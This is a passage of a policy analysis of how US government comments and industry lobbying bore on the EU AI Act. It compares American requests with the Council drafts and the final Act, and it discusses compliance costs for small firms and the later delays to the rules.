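Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and the story describes divisions within departments as well as between them. A summary in IAPP's *The latest on AI policy and governance* is less careful and says that the White House and the Commerce Department as a whole favoured the European approach. National Security Council spokesman Adam Hodge said only that the administration was working towards a "cohesive and comprehensive approach".

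The split remained in October, when Bloomberg reported that Washington was sending the EU mixed messages. The US government had pushed back when the Commission first proposed the Act in 2021, but some officials had since become more open to mandatory rules as AI developers and ethicists warned of possible harms.

### The State Department analysis

Bloomberg published its story about the State Department's analysis on 6 October 2023, during the trilogues. The department had shared its comments with European counterparts "in recent weeks", according to people familiar with the matter, and had included line-by-line edits of some provisions. Both the department and the Commission declined to comment. The documents do not appear to be public, so the press reports are the only evidence of what they contain.

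As the Borneo Bulletin reprint describes it, the analysis dealt mainly with Parliament's version of the Act and made four criticisms:

- Some rules relied on terms that were "vague or undefined".
- Parliament focused on how companies develop AI models, whereas the United States preferred to regulate the risks of how people use them.
- The costs of compliance would favour companies with the resources to pay them and hurt smaller firms.
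- The rules could reduce the expected gains in productivity, discourage investment in AI research in Europe, and lead to a "migration of jobs and investment" to other markets.

The reports contain no estimate of these costs. They quote the analysis directly on investment and jobs but only paraphrase it on small firms. The reprint's headline, that the EU's policy would "only benefit 'Big Tech'", goes further than the story.

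Bloomberg does not say which terms the Americans found vague, but Article 28b, for example, required "appropriate" data governance and "appropriate" levels of interpretability without explaining what would be enough. EU product law commonly leaves such details to technical standards, and the article required providers to take account of standards and benchmarking guidance. However, only the duty to reduce energy use had to wait until the standards were ready. The American criticism was fair in this respect, because the other duties could have applied before there were standards for meeting them.

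The second criticism is hard to reconcile with the 2022 non-paper, in which US officials argued that a model's provider should not have to manage risks that depend on uses it cannot see. Parliament responded to the same difficulty with duties that mostly concern development, which the provider does control, but the State Department then objected to the focus on development. If a law can hold the provider responsible neither for unknown uses nor for how it built the model, it can regulate little except the conduct of the provider's customers. The department may have proposed a solution in its line-by-line edits, but the press reports do not describe those edits.

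The argument about investment is also incomplete as reported. The department reasoned that training large language models takes a lot of resources, but a company that can afford to train one of the largest models can probably afford to document it too. Compliance costs would matter more to a start-up training a smaller model on a tight budget, though we can't say how much more without figures.

One of Bloomberg's sources said that the Americans had offered their comments in a spirit of cooperation, and that some EU governments shared their concerns. European businesses were also concerned. TNW's *EU’s AI Act will hurt smaller companies, US warns* (2023) reports that in June, executives from some of Europe's biggest companies had written to the EU institutions that the draft would jeopardise the continent's competitiveness. *Foreshadowing Biden’s AI Executive Order* (2023), an analysis by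 the American law firm Mintz, mentions both the 2022 non-paper and the 2023 document, and describes the administration's position as "qualified disagreement" with the Act.

The Chamber of Commerce had also approached the US government shortly before. On 13 September 2023 it published *FINAL Chamber Comments EUAI Act Administration* (Chorlins, 2023), whose title indicates comments on the Act for the Biden administration. The State Department sent its analysis to Europe at around the same time, which suggests that it might have borrowed from the comments, though it may have finished its analysis first. The text of the comments does not appear to be available to check. On 29 September about fifteen associations, including CCIA and BSA, asked the Council and Parliament to avoid strict requirements for general-purpose systems, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU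 not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

### Which small firms would pay

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which says it represents 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, took almost the opposite view from the State Department. Its paper *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* pointed out that small firms usually lack the money and technical resources to train advanced models, and tend to rent access to them from a handful of large companies. The alliance therefore wanted the law to divide duties between the large companies and the firms that build on their models.

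The alliance repeated the argument in December 2023, in response to a non-paper in which France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves. According to Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes*, the alliance said self-regulation would shift the "responsibility of compliance" to the small firms using the models. It called for outside assessments of large foundation models so that the firms building on them would not bear heavy compliance costs.

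The two claims are about different companies. The State Department's claim is most plausible for small firms that train their own models. Article 28b did not exempt them, although the Council's July 2022 draft had exempted small companies from equivalent duties. Jonas Andrulis, chief executive of one such firm, the German language model developer Aleph Alpha, said at the public panel in Luleå that regulatory uncertainty was already slowing development in the EU, and recommended limiting regulation to what was necessary.

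The alliance's claim concerns firms that build products on other companies' models. These firms probably far outnumber model developers, since few companies can afford to train a large model. A firm selling a hiring tool would have to meet the high-risk requirements whether or not the law regulated the model inside it. Without documentation from the model's developer, it would have to do more testing itself, so relaxing the rules for developers could increase costs for such firms.

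The best reply to the alliance is the Chamber's point, in its March letter, that firms that depend on AI models would also suffer if the rules led developers to withhold those models from Europe. But the letter gives no evidence of how likely that was. The alliance asked for a tiered system, with stricter duties for the largest developers and lighter ones for start-ups, which would have met much of both concerns.

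DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a technology trade association, gave the most specific figure in the debate. It claimed in a joint statement on 23 November that a firm with 50 employees could face compliance costs of "well over €300,000" for a single AI-enabled product, and attributed the figure to Commission data. If the figure is right, the Act was a serious burden for small companies. But the estimate is for putting a product on the market, so it does not show what Parliament's rules would have cost the developer of a foundation model. The estimate arguably supports the alliance's case, because it shows how much a small firm could lose if it had to do more of the compliance work.

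Later evidence supports the general complaint about small firms more than the specific one about model rules. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the heads of leading European companies called for a two-year pause in applying the Act, citing its complexity and its effect on competitiveness. Those companies were large, so their appeal is weak evidence of the costs to small ones. A more relevant 2026 text from the Council of the EU cites data indicating that the Act's duty to promote AI literacy creates an additional burden "particularly for smaller enterprises", and proposes changing that duty. But the duty applies to providers and deployers of AI systems in general and has little to do with training foundation models.

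In June 2026 Parliament also voted to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as those used in employment and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The European Outdoor Group, a trade association, says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place first. This reason resembles the objection that companies might have to comply before they were told how, but the State Department had mainly criticized the rules for models rather than those for high-risk systems.

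## What the EU changed, and whether American pressure explains it

The table compares the American requests of 2022 with three later versions of the law: the Czech presidency's compromise text of 23 September 2022, the general approach the Council adopted that December, and the final Act, Regulation 2024/1689. It marks each request as met, partly met or refused, based only on the wording. A match does not mean that the Americans caused the change, and the presidency may have finished the September text before the American paper arrived.

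### The requests and the legal texts

| US request | Compromise text, 23 September 2022 | General approach, December 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI: divide duties between the original maker and firms that put it to high-risk uses | Partly met. The Commission would adapt the high-risk requirements in a later act | Partly met. Same plan, but the Commission must also consider the "AI value chain" | Met. Model makers have their own duties, and makers of high-risk systems have the high-risk ones |
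| Definition of AI: leave out simple rule-based software | Partly met. A recital excludes it, but the definition covers "knowledge based approaches" | Partly met. Almost the same definition | Partly met. The definition lists no techniques, and the exclusion is still only in a recital |
| High-risk systems: assess each one individually and allow appeals | Partly met. A listed system escapes if a person validates its output and the output is "purely accessory" to a decision | Partly met. A listed system escapes if its output is "purely accessory" and unlikely to cause significant risk | Partly met. A listed system escapes if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions. No special appeal |
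| Foreign authorities: exempt border management and informal cooperation too | Refused. Only agreements on law enforcement and judicial cooperation count | Refused. Same wording | Partly met. Informal police and judicial cooperation counts, but not border management |
| Source code: define when access is "necessary" and allow objections | Refused. The presidency lists no change | Refused. No definition or objection procedure | Refused. Same two conditions for access |
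| AI Board: include like-minded governments, at least in a sub-group | Refused. The presidency lists no such change | Refused. The sub-group is for companies, civil society and experts | Refused. The Board must help with foreign cooperation, but foreign governments get no seat |
| "Digital sovereignty": delete or define the phrase | Partly met. "Open strategic autonomy" replaces it, without a definition | Partly met. Same wording | Met. Neither phrase is in the article on standards |
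| Deepfakes in art: allow a notice in a film's credits | Partly met. A recital protects artistic freedom | Met. Evidently creative works are exempt, subject to safeguards | Met. The notice must not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work |

The final Act gave the Americans what they had asked for on general-purpose AI in 2022. It separates the model maker's duties from its customers' duties, and does not make every model maker carry out the risk management meant for high-risk systems. But it did not follow the State Department's position in 2023, which was that the EU should regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. The Act requires most model makers to document their training. It also presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties, if its training took more than 10^25 calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), a threshold that depends entirely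 on how the company built the model.

The American officials had wanted the duty to share information with firms building on a general-purpose system deleted or clarified, but every version of the Act kept it. In September the presidency tied the duty to the Act's confidentiality rules and let the Commission specify what companies had to share. The final Act protects trade secrets but does not provide the compensation the Americans requested.

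The requests that concerned the US government itself had little success in the Council. The presidency left the exemption for foreign authorities unchanged and kept the requirement of a "specific" threat for live facial recognition by police. It also did not act on the Americans' point about grammar in the same sentence, which still referred to the "critical infrastructure" of "natural persons". In the final Act, the threat must also be imminent. The final Act widened the exemption for foreign authorities, but only for countries that provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

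### Who answers for a hiring tool

Suppose company A makes a language model, and company B builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the Council of the EU's general approach, B becomes the provider of a new high-risk system. B must manage the tool's risks, check its data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. B must also assess the tool's compliance, without an outside inspector, and register in the EU database.

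A has to meet the high-risk requirements too, but only after the Commission has adapted them to general-purpose systems, which it has to do within 18 months of the law entering into force. The September text did not expressly apply this delay to some of A's other duties, such as monitoring the system after sale, but the general approach postponed those as well. A also has to give B the information B needs to comply.

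A can avoid all these duties if it excludes, in good faith, every high-risk use in its instructions. It is also exempt if it is a small or medium-sized company with no partner or linked companies. In either case, B still has all its own duties, but the law gives B no right to A's information.

Parliament's version removed both ways A could avoid duties. A would have to meet the duties for foundation models regardless of its size or instructions, and would have to help B with documentation and technical access. B would have to meet the high-risk duties unless its tool posed no significant risk. Companies could judge this themselves and notify the authorities, an option that Corporate Europe Observatory called "a major loophole".

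Under the final Act, A must:

- write technical documentation and give it to regulators on request;
- give B documentation on what the model can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

If A releases the model under a free and open-source licence, the first two duties do not apply unless the model poses systemic risk. If it does, A must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack.

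Under the final Act, B has all the high-risk duties. The four conditions almost certainly don't exempt it, because ranking applicants normally involves profiling, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The employer that uses the tool must follow B's instructions, assign people to oversee the tool and tell applicants about it.

This division largely answers the Americans' "limited visibility" argument. A is responsible for facts about its model, and B for the consequences of using it in hiring. But A's duties are much lighter than Parliament wanted. Unless its model poses systemic risk, A does not have to reduce foreseeable risks, check its training data for bias or set up a quality management system. B may therefore have to do more testing itself, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance had feared.

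### European reactions to the American papers

No EU official appears to have replied publicly and by name to either American paper, and the Commission declined to comment on the second. Bloomberg reported that some member states shared the American concerns. This is plausible because, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the French government openly said that the proposed obligations for foundation models were too stringent.

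The strongest criticism came from Schyns, who accused the US of "unusually overt" interference. "Interference" seems too strong, because governments often comment on each other's draft laws, and the EU had opened this one to comments through the World Trade Organization. "Overt" also fits poorly, because the US sent its paper privately and the public saw it only after the press obtained a copy. That privacy is a better reason to complain, since people who disagreed with the Americans could not answer arguments they had not seen.

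Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Politico, also reported one of the American edits. In August 2023 the US government sent European policymakers a non-paper with "suggested edits", probably the State Department analysis or an earlier version of it. Parliament wanted independent experts to help evaluate foundation models, and the Americans suggested that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

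Microsoft went further and asked the EU to remove the references to independent experts. The final Act is closer to Microsoft's position. It requires model evaluations only for models with systemic risk, and a recital lets companies choose between internal and independent external testing. If anyone outside the EU institutions influenced that change, it was more likely Microsoft.

### Did the non-paper change the Council's text?

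The largest change to the rules on general-purpose AI was leaving the details to the Commission, and it is hard to attribute to the non-paper. In its note of 23 September, the Czech presidency wrote that it had based the new text on written comments from member states. These were due by 2 September, before the presidency had circulated the revision that the Americans were commenting on. American diplomats may have influenced some of these comments through earlier contacts, but there is no public evidence that they did.

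The presidency had other reasons for several of the changes the Americans wanted. It replaced "digital sovereignty" with "open strategic autonomy" because the Council had already approved that term in April 2022. On 5 July it consulted governments on the definition of AI and on high-risk classification, and it put the most popular options into its July draft. European companies wanted these changes too. BusinessEurope (2022), a lobby group for European businesses, praised the Council's work on both points, although it remained "gravely troubled" by the Act as a whole.

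An American paper that arrived in October could still have affected the changes made between late September and late November. Three of them resemble American requests:

- In its fourth compromise text, the presidency told the Commission to consider the "specificities of the AI value chain" when adapting the rules for general-purpose systems.
- It rewrote the filter for high-risk systems. Listed systems would now be high-risk "unless" their output was purely accessory and unlikely to lead to significant risk. The Americans had asked for similar wording, "unless excluded pursuant to Article 6", in the annex that lists those systems.
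- It moved the protection for creative works from a recital into the article on deepfakes.

Each of these changes has another plausible explanation. Belgium's comments of 10 October had discussed responsibilities in the "value chain". The Council of the European Union's *Member State comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA* shows that at least one government was reviewing the paragraph on the high-risk filter. The Commission's original proposal had contained an exception for the arts, which an earlier compromise text had deleted.

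The change to the high-risk filter is the one most likely to reflect American influence, because its wording is close to the request. But "unless" is a common way to write an exception. Minutes or drafts showing who proposed the new sentence would settle the matter, but none appear to be public. The refused requests are also evidence against strong American influence, since a presidency working from the American paper would probably have accepted at least the grammatical correction.

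### The pressure on the final negotiations

The US government's influence is even harder to isolate in the 2023 trilogues, because so many others were lobbying for similar changes. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI involving senior Commission officials that year, 84 of them with companies or trade associations. Google and Microsoft sent position papers to member states. Meta sent them a 134-page document with the three institutions' versions in three columns and its own preferred wording in a fourth.

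The high-risk filter had many other supporters. Uber told the Commission that it was "problematic" to classify all employment systems as high-risk without a "case-by-case assessment". During the trilogues the Commission proposed three conditions under which a listed system would not be high-risk. Parliament's legal service objected that the proposal left companies too much room to decide for themselves, but the negotiators agreed to the filters in principle in late October 2023. Since the Council and Parliament had each already proposed some kind of filter, the final Act would very probably have had one without American intervention.

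The strongest known pressure on the rules for general-purpose AI came from inside the EU. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. France and Germany had their own AI companies to consider. France hoped that Mistral AI, a start-up founded that year, would become a European rival to OpenAI, and Germany had the start-up Aleph Alpha. Mistral's founders had worked for Google and Meta, but this is weak evidence that Washington was behind the French position.

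The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online, and kept binding rules for general-purpose models. The three governments, the American administration and the largest technology companies had all wanted weaker rules. They may well have helped to make the duties lighter than those Parliament had proposed, but the public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

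### The 2025 letter and the position in late 2026

The next known American intervention concerned compliance with the Act. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. Model makers can use this voluntary code to show that they meet their duties under the Act.

Several European governments also received the letter, so it took much the same route as the American comments of 2022. The demand was blunter than those article-by-article comments, because the Mission reportedly argued against adopting the code as it then stood. The full letter does not appear to be public, so it is hard to tell which parts of the code the Mission objected to, or whether any of them changed in response. The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter, and published the final code in July 2025.

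The TTC does not seem to have played any part in this. It held its sixth ministerial meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024 and does not appear to have met at that level since.

The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although makers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine makers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

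The EU has been more willing to delay the rules for high-risk systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), dated 8 July, postpones them. European companies had also asked for a pause, so the delay is poor evidence of American influence. The postponed duties are also not the ones that most concerned the State Department. A company that releases a new language model in late 2026 must comply with the Act straight away, while a company with a hiring tool has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements.
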